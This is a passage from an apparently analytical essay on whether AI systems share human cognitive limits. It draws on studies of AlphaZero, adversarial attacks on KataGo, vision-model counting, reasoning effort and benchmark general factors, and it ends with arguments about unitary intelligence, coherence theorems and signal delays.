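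Predictions of Stockfish's overall score for a position were very poor at first, but from 64,000 steps onwards they explained more than 75 percent of the variation in the score. Many other concepts became much easier to predict starting at about 32,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter from about 32,000. Human beginners also start with material, and by 128,000 steps the network's implied piece values had settled close to the ones beginners learn.

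Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions from games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the version at 64,000 steps judged king safety better.

Humans and AlphaZero are very different systems, but the same task and the same inability to search it completely led both to the same shortcut of using material to judge positions. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so human data can't explain the resemblance. The task alone can't explain it either, because a player who could search every line to the end would know whether each position was won, lost or drawn, and wouldn't need to value a rook. Material helps a player who has to judge a position long before the game is over.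 The resemblance is therefore good evidence for premise 3.

The evidence for a shared order of learning is weaker. Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before slower positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that limited search is the reason. An untrained network rates almost all moves as equally promising, so a fixed amount of search can't reach far ahead, and it reaches further as the network learns to ignore bad moves. In test games, doubling training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added 365 rating points from tactical openings and 343 from positional ones. The next doubling added 152 and 123 points, though one might expect the larger gain to be from positional openings if positional skill came later.

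AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. Almost all recorded human games before 1800 began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players added alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 legal first moves alike and then came to favor fewer of them. Measured by entropy, human variety grew from the equivalent of about 1.3 equally likely first moves to about 3.7, while AlphaZero's shrank from 20 to about seven or eight.

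Separate training runs didn't always learn to play chess the same way. Against one common opening, the Ruy Lopez, two runs chose the Berlin defence about 90 percent of the time, and two others nearly always chose an older reply. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. Evidently, the pressure to win determined how much each run valued a rook, but left its preference between these replies to chance.

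McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether the network actually uses a concept. The method also finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and it barely detected some of those, many about pawns.

### Chess ideas that people had to learn

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for simple patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and only if another AI system could learn to use it. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

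In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would play. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's new ideas often combined familiar concepts in ways that went against traditional advice. They suspect that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a given position, while AlphaZero formed its own.

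People could learn something from a system that plays far better than they do, which is evidence against a strict version of the chimpanzee analogy. But the researchers had discarded ideas that were hard to teach, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn. The four players were also among the best in the world, and they may have improved partly through practice with the puzzles.

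### A weakness that people don't share

Go programs provide the clearest example of AI limits that differ from human ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person and learned mainly by playing itself. These programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They steered it into serious blunders with strategies that a competent human player would have countered.

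The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and beat such programs without help from a computer. Training KataGo on games against the attackers did not remove the central weakness.

This broadly fits the argument from goal achieving, because people's learned shortcuts also fail in unfamiliar situations. But nobody could have found KataGo's weakness by studying human mistakes, because it lay in a part of the game that people handle well. The argument can be used to predict that a superhuman system will have blind spots, but it gives little help in finding them.

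### Counting and searching in pictures

Someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to keep track of which color goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People manage it by attending to objects one at a time, and when rushed they sometimes report a combination that isn't there. They can also tell how many objects there are at a glance only up to about four to six, and have to count larger numbers one by one.

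In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI models have similar trouble. Their colleagues included Griffiths and Cohen, whose theories of human limits were discussed earlier. The team used four models that take both images and text: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four are now well behind the best models.

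In a search task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular object among up to 50 others. They were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, however many there were. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, because the target shared a feature with every other object. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. People show the same contrast between the two tasks.

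In a counting task, the image-and-text models were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six. Four image generators failed at about the same point when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods. The image-and-text models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

The researchers then asked the models to describe crowded scenes. A picture with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors when a picture contained more of these groups. Splitting a picture into parts reduced the errors. On one set of puzzles, GPT-4v listed all the features correctly 85 percent of the time from a single image and every time from three separate images.

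Campbell and colleagues attribute these failures to interference between shared representations, the same problem that Musslick and Cohen described in people. Human data could explain part of the counting result, since captions probably seldom give exact numbers for more than a handful of objects. It doesn't explain the search result, where the models did perfectly or poorly with the same number of objects, depending on which features the objects shared. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) also found direct evidence inside such models that they track objects with a kind of index based on position, and that their binding errors come from failures of this index.

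When AI models miscount objects, the information may reach them intact and get lost later. According to a survey of recent work in *GeoScope* (2026), researchers can read the number of objects from the early stages of a model's vision system, and differences in counting performance depend more on the language part. The survey also reports that models tend to underestimate large numbers and to give round answers such as 5 and 10. The tendency toward round numbers may well come from human writing.

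Current models count much further. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash counted dots reliably up to about 150, though the true limit could be anywhere from 100 to 200. It used hidden reasoning to do this, typically about 480 tokens per answer and more than 3,100 for 150 dots. It did worse on photographs, giving the exact number only 52 percent of the time for pictures with 8 to 80 objects. Even the best models were exactly right only about 20 percent of the time when there were more than 60 objects.

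The same tests approximate the second change in the table, because the researchers could switch off reasoning in some smaller models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 mini's reliable range fell from seven objects to two, and a small Gemini model's fell from seven to four. This supports the shared-constraint explanation. Like people, a system that has to answer at a glance can handle only a few objects, but it can handle more if it has time to work through them.

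Extra steps don't always help, though. *GeoScope*'s survey found that asking a model to list objects, point at them or reason about them doesn't consistently improve its counting unless it has had suitable training. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse when it had to write out its count, with a range of 80 dots instead of 150.

Visual search has changed in a similar way. People who find one target in a crowded display often miss the others, which is a problem for radiologists and baggage screeners. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT-5.5 on displays with several targets and found no sign of this. Both models produced more reasoning as the targets and clutter increased. On the most crowded displays, GPT-5.5 used over a thousand tokens, about ten times as many as Claude. The study collected no human data, so its comparison with people relies on earlier research.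 The results still suggest that these models now handle crowded scenes by reasoning more, without the loss of accuracy seen in people.

Modern vision models still have a binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes them as markedly worse than the brain at matching objects with their features, especially in cluttered scenes.

### How long models reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Arithmetic took the least effort for both groups, and puzzles about how one grid of coloured squares becomes another took the most.

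*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlation between the time people took on problems and the number of tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 used to reason about them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step, and 0 would mean no such relation. The correlation between the averages for each type of problem was 0.97, but there were only seven types. Within a type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so human times predict roughly a third of the variation in the length of the model's reasoning.

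The task could explain much of this, since a long sum takes more steps than a short one for people and models alike. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore used problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. Each problem gave two observations from a short story and two explanations for what happened in between, and the task was to pick the more plausible explanation. Arthur divided 160 such problems among four groups, 120 people in all, and ran seven reasoning models on all 160.

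After allowing for text length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. GPT-OSS-120B was the closest match, accounting for 35 percent of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20, but the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable.

People and models also made similar mistakes. Human accuracy was 82.5 percent on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and hadn't just memorised the answers. But when people choose between two options and are right less than half the time, the official answer may be doubtful, so some of the shared errors could come from the problems.

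Hu and Wang summarise several published criticisms of the original experiment. Vankov and colleagues changed how much effort a model was supposed to make and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, as well as long stretches of reasoning for sums as easy as 2 + 2. Dujmović compared the two systems to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can be correlated even though they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how a rational solver spends effort, not in the underlying algorithm. On that reading, the finding supports shared kinds of limits but is little evidence of similar organisation.

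Hu and Wang varied the effort setting for two models on six tasks and found that the match with human times hardly changed. But the setting barely changed the amount of reasoning on some tasks, so this is a poor test of what a real increase in resources would do. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit clearly slows people down when a sum is written in numerals but not when it is written in words, and the larger model showed the same difference.

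They also cite earlier work on models that learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, which had learned through rewards for correct answers. The imitators' reasoning looked much the same, but its correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the stronger models. This is evidence against the idea that the match comes merely from copying a human style of writing, although all these models were first trained on a great deal of human text.

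*OckBench* (2025) found that models generally use more tokens as problems get harder, but that their token use on problems they almost never solve is erratic and often very high. According to Simon's account of attention, a mind needs some way to give up, and unlike people, these models often seem to lack a good one. The amount of reasoning also depends on the model's ability. In the Qwen3.5 family, a small model averaged about 116,000 tokens per problem and got 21.5 percent right, while a much larger one averaged about 26,000 and got 67.5 percent right. Problems that are harder for people may also tend to be harder for models, but their difficulty doesn't determine how much work they take.

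### Do different networks converge?

If limited resources leave few workable designs, separately trained networks should end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, makes a similar proposal. It holds that networks with different training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied tasks drive this convergence.

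Researchers compare two networks by checking which things each one represents similarly. An image model may represent photographs of cats and dogs similarly and photographs of lorries differently. If a language model shows the same pattern for the words "cat", "dog" and "lorry", the two models' representations are partly alike, even though one was trained only on images and the other only on text.

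*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists some reasons people have given for expecting representations to converge. One is that training tends to favour simple representations. Another is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so the choice narrows as goals become more complex. This second reason is almost the same as premise 3, applied to representations.

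Later tests have weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the measurements. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains their objection that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, so part of the apparent convergence may be spurious. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applied a correction and found that models still represent similar relationships between things, and that this similarity generally increases with the models' capacity. The similarity was much weaker when the test also required similar distances, much as two maps of an underground railway can show the stations in the same order but different distances apart.

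So some of the convergence is probably real, but it is among AI systems. Developers train most of these networks by similar methods, on text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take, so human data remains a possible explanation. Similar representations also needn't produce similar limits. For example, two networks could both group cats with dogs even if only one could count the cats.

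### Which resemblances last

Some human-like errors have appeared in language models and disappeared within a few years. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer too quickly that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that intuitive errors of this general kind then "disappeared in ChatGPT".

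Most models don't make some other human errors, even though they learned from human text. Suppose the grass is wet, from either rain or a sprinkler. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most language models don't share this bias and reason more strictly by rules. People seem to allow for causes that nobody has mentioned, which may be sensible in real life. The models' approach could therefore fail when the problem itself involves uncertainty.

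The errors that faded were specific, such as wrong answers to trick questions or miscounting six objects. More general resemblances to people have lasted better. Current models still spend more effort on harder problems and do better in crowded scenes when they have time to work through them. Both are ways of coping with limited resources, and models still need them, although more resources have so far let models handle harder tasks before failing. A 2024 forecast that machine vision would stop at about five objects would have been wrong within two years, but crowded pictures are still harder for models than simple ones.

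## Is intelligence a single quantity?

The argument from goal achieving ends with a rejection of predictions that assume a unitary intelligence. "Unitary" can mean that intelligence is a single quantity, measurable by one number, that rises or falls as a whole, or that an advanced system acts as a single agent with one consistent set of goals and beliefs. These are separate claims. For example, a large company might outperform a small one at everything even though its departments worked against each other.

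Forecasts of rapid growth often assume a single quantity. In the simplest version, an AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its current intelligence $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I(t) = I_0\,e^{kt}$$

Here $I_0$ is the starting level and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 0.7 per year, intelligence doubles about once a year. For this formula to work, the number that describes the AI's intelligence must determine how quickly the AI can improve itself. The number must also have units of equal size, or nobody could tell when it had doubled.

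*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units that show how much more capable one system is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets 4. Ratings based on contests have a clear meaning, but only as chances of winning. A student whose chance of beating a classmate rises from 50 to 73 to 88 percent has taken two equal steps on such a scale, but hasn't necessarily learned the same amount of maths each time. A forecast of exponential growth therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. If a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and it isn't obvious which of the two should be called "intelligence".

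### Three meanings of intelligence

A writer who goes by Fods12 attacked Bostrom's use of the word in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Fods12, Bostrom's book moves between three meanings:

- *Human task range:* the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform.
- *A single scale:* general mental effectiveness, measured by one number, rather like IQ.
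- *Means-ends skill:* skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal.

Fods12 argues that the case for rapid self-improvement switches between meanings of "intelligence". It first treats intelligence as the range of tasks a mind can do. Building AI is a human task, so an AI that exceeded the human range would be better at it. But the claim that this would lead to exponential growth requires intelligence to be a single scale. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there may be no one variable to put into the equation. If it is a single scale, a machine might still score high, for example by passing IQ tests, and be useless at building better AIs.

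The critique finds the same problem elsewhere in the book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Fods12 thinks this follows easily from the human task range but not from skill at planning alone. Bostrom also argues that an AI could have an absurd final goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. Fods12 finds this plausible for a mere planner, but not for an agent that can also ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires. A table in the post rates how likely each outcome would be under each meaning:

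| Meaning | Rapid self-improvement | Every superpower | An absurd final goal | Goals that never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human task range | Very unlikely | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| A single scale | Likely | Very unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Means-ends skill | Unclear | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fods12 judges that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all four outcomes likely, and considers this fatal to Bostrom's argument. But these ratings are Fods12's own judgements, and the meanings don't exclude one another. Anything that can do every cognitive task people can do can also plan, so an argument can rely on both facts about the same system. The objection succeeds only for outcomes that require the AI to *lack* some ability. Absurd goals might be one such outcome, if reflection would lead an agent to give them up.

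Several commenters replied to this point. One mentioned high-functioning sociopaths, who do most things well without sharing other people's attitudes. Another noted that some famous intellectuals understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still wanted terrible things. Fods12 answered that a reflective agent might keep goals opposed to human values, but would become dissatisfied with extremely narrow ones. That would rule out Bostrom's paperclip scenario but leave much of the danger.

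### Growth without a single scale

The replies about self-improvement are stronger. One commenter called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could make progress on several variables at once. Another added that the variables could reinforce each other. For example, let $x$ be an AI's skill at writing AI software and $y$ its skill at designing chips, and suppose that each skill improves only with the help of the other:

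$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.9\,y \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.1\,x$$

Neither skill contributes directly to its own growth, but both eventually grow exponentially. Their growth rate settles at $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$ per year, so both double about every 2.3 years, with $x$ three times as large as $y$. The system's eigenvalues (the growth rates of its basic patterns) are 0.3 and −0.3, so one positive eigenvalue is enough for runaway growth. The commenter thought that all of them had to be positive.

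Fods12 accepted that this could happen but said that Bostrom hadn't argued for it, and that abilities might just as easily inhibit each other. The ability to improve a skill might also have little to do with the skill itself. Someone can write an excellent chess program without playing chess well, so getting better at chess wouldn't lead to better chess programs.

The chess example shows that many abilities play no part in self-improvement, but a few that do could be enough to sustain it. Another commenter pointed out that an AI better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving each ability. Fods12 agreed that it would be better at designing AIs, but denied that exponential growth follows. That seems right, since slow experiments could still hold back an AI that had ideas much faster than people do. Growth equations with many variables allow a runaway process, but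 whether one occurs depends on how the abilities interact, which nobody has measured.

### Is there a ladder of minds?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects a single scale for intelligence. He observes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence combines many kinds of thinking, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

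Kelly then argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any single AI to do everything better. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution. Together, machines can outrun and outlift any person, but after 200 years no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

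In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura replies to Kelly and to similar arguments by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kaura accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that an AI much better than people at the things that matter for influencing the world could be dangerous even if it were bad at other tasks, such as remembering where acorns are buried. Kaura also disputes that being better at one mental ability usually means being worse at others. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and savants with one extraordinary skill and severe deficits elsewhere are rare.

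Where human abilities do compete, Kaura traces much of the conflict to biology. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons can't get much smaller before random misfiring disrupts them. People also can't switch off one way of thinking when it interferes with another, while a machine might be able to turn its modules on and off to suit the task. Kaura admits that machines will have trade-offs too, and that nobody knows where those begin.

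Kaura makes the stronger argument here. A trade-off limits what an agent can do with fixed resources, but AI developers keep adding resources. A cheap camera has to sacrifice either sharpness or zoom, but an expensive one can beat it at both. Kelly's comparison with machines is also less reassuring than he intends, because a system that could operate all of those machines would have their combined abilities. An agent's ability to achieve goals includes what it can do with tools, so a generalist that is mediocre at chess can make up for it by running a chess engine.

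Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. That was a fair question in 2017, but machines have since passed the best people in so many fields that the question is now a weak objection.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two prominent AI researchers had a related argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people are under an illusion that their own intelligence is general, and he gives chess as an example. "We suck" at it, he said, because we lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

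Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He considered a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought human brains come close to this. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

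Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun, reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

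A simple count supports the claim about the tiny fraction. Consider rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs. Most of these rules can't be described much more briefly than by listing all of their answers, about $10^{18}$ of them, which nobody could learn in a lifetime. But such rules have no pattern, and hardly anyone would want to learn one. The same objection applies to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also use. The theorem states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but patternless problems dominate that average. The Legg–Hutter measure gives simpler environments more weight, so some agents score higher than others.

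Their practical argument is stronger. A system learning many unrelated tasks with a limited budget may learn each of them less well, so they doubt that one AI will be the best at both protein folding and doing laundry. But they accept that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, as some large models already do.

Hassabis describes what a brain could do without limits, while LeCun describes what it can do with them. LeCun's claim is more relevant to the argument from goal achieving, because that argument is about finite agents. But his claim doesn't make people harder to surpass. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want an AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. If human abilities are a narrow set shaped by evolution, there is also less reason to think they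 are close to any limit.

### What the benchmarks have in common

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether intelligence is a single quantity. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained this. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

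The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is set by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

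A further test is to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, called the first principal component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half of the variation. Other analyses, mostly of fewer and more similar benchmarks, give higher figures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks and gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for people. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79 percent for 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks.

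These figures partly reflect improvement in models over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a comparison of models released years apart will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor. In both cases, a strong common factor remained after the adjustment.

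Different benchmarks may also test the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models, and treats this as both evidence of a general capability and a limitation of the ten benchmarks it used. Studies using other tests and statistical rules have found three or eight factors. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts to the lack of a set of tests that covers all the relevant abilities.

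Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, of borderline significance. Models score high on it if they are good at acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this as a description of Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025.

Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. With the linear methods that worked best, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one. On four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, the two extra factors reduced the error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With a different family of methods, the single factor did better. One number therefore summarises these models well, though it probably misses something.

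The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer divided models by release date and found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. But the last group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

### What a common factor would prove

A common factor describes how members of a group differ, and several causes could produce it. Richer households tend to have larger homes, newer cars and better teeth. One factor, wealth, would explain much of the variation in all three, but improving one doesn't improve the others. Similarly, a developer with more money and data may improve a model's coding, maths and writing through separate efforts.

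Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

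Runaway growth would be easier in the deep world, where an AI that improved its general ability would also get better at every part of AI research. In the contingent world, it would have to improve at each part separately. We can't determine which world we live in from a correlation, but we could find out by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how much it improves at others.

A common factor also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 percent on a maths test, and 2, 4 and 6 percent on a test of understanding videos. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, even though every model does badly on the video test. Factor analysis can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

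ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. These models already did well on many tests that most people would fail, so no single scale of intelligence could have ranked people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

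The gap closed within eight months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard test set-up and 100 percent in one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). So even on one benchmark, a model's score depends partly on the software around it.

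### Better on every dimension

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, an AI could exceed people on all of them. A car that is faster, safer and cheaper than another is better, however one weighs speed against safety. Similarly, "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a system that does every cognitive task better than people do. Bostrom's definition sets roughly this standard, and it doesn't require the abilities to form a single quantity.

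The number of dimensions affects how likely an AI is to exceed people on all of them at any given time. Suppose there are 20 important abilities, and an AI has a 90 percent chance of exceeding people at each. Its chance of exceeding people at all 20 is only about 12 percent if the abilities are independent, but close to 90 percent if they rise and fall together. The benchmark results put today's models somewhere between these extremes. The odds also change over time, because developers can see where a model is weak and work on that, as the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

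An AI with a few weak abilities could still be very powerful if it could use tools or hire people to make up for them. This wouldn't work for a weakness that nobody had noticed, such as the blind spot that let human players beat KataGo.

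## Would an advanced system act as one agent?

Governments often fail to act as a single agent with consistent goals and beliefs. A health ministry may pay for campaigns against smoking while the agriculture ministry subsidises tobacco farmers, and the two may base their plans on different population forecasts. Many warnings about superintelligence assume that it, by contrast, would have consistent beliefs and use all its abilities to pursue one goal.

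### The argument from exploitation

The usual reason for this assumption is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be made to lose money. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. If it starts with juice, a trader can swap it coffee, then tea, then juice again. The agent has the same drink as before but has lost three pennies. The trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent's money runs out.

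A capable agent should notice such losses and put a stop to them. Some AI safety writers go further and conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the value the agent gives to outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if it takes action $a$. An agent that always picks the action with the highest $EU$ has a single ranking of all possible outcomes, so it has one consistent set of goals.

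Writers often say that "coherence theorems" prove this, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
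- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence:* if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

This theorem doesn't involve exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be exploited, because it will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no conditions on what the agent wants. The complete class theorem covers choices as well as beliefs, but it assumes completeness and transitivity from the start.

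Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave them a dollar worse off. They can avoid this money pump by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences. Thornley proves that this policy always works for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict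 its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four conditions in 2022, but the ones for the other three assume completeness.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible arguments for it. Some people use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice to some kind of consistency, so part of the dispute is about what the term means. Thornley still seems right that avoiding sure losses doesn't require a single ranking of all outcomes.

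A group can have preferential gaps. Suppose two people own a house together and will exchange it only for one that neither of them likes less. One cares about its market value and the other about the garden. They have no joint preference between a more valuable house and one with a better garden, and slightly raising the value of the first wouldn't change that. But nobody can run a money pump on them, because no series of exchanges can leave them with a house that both like less than the one they started with. An AI made of parts with different goals could protect itself in the same way.

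Removing inconsistencies also takes effort. In a later debate about the experiments described below, a commenter argued that an agent with limited resources may gain more by pursuing its goals despite its inconsistencies than by removing them first. This fits premise 2. A finite agent has good reason to fix the inconsistencies that most hinder its goals and leave the rest.

### How long a signal takes

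Physics gives a different reason to doubt that a very large system would act as one agent. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a machine the size of the Earth. In that time, a processor running at one gigahertz completes about 42 million cycles. If each decision took a million cycles, the processor would have to make about 42 decisions before a signal could arrive from the far side. A colonial governor who made one important decision a day and waited six weeks for a ship from the capital was in much the same position.

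Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this problem by comparing the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one part takes to complete one step. The figures below for chips and brains come from Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, and the other two assume signals travel in a straight line at the speed of light.

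| System | Time for a signal to cross | Time for one local step | Local steps per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Human brain | A few to 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds or more | 0.1 to 10 |
| Data centre 300 metres across | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond | 1,000 |
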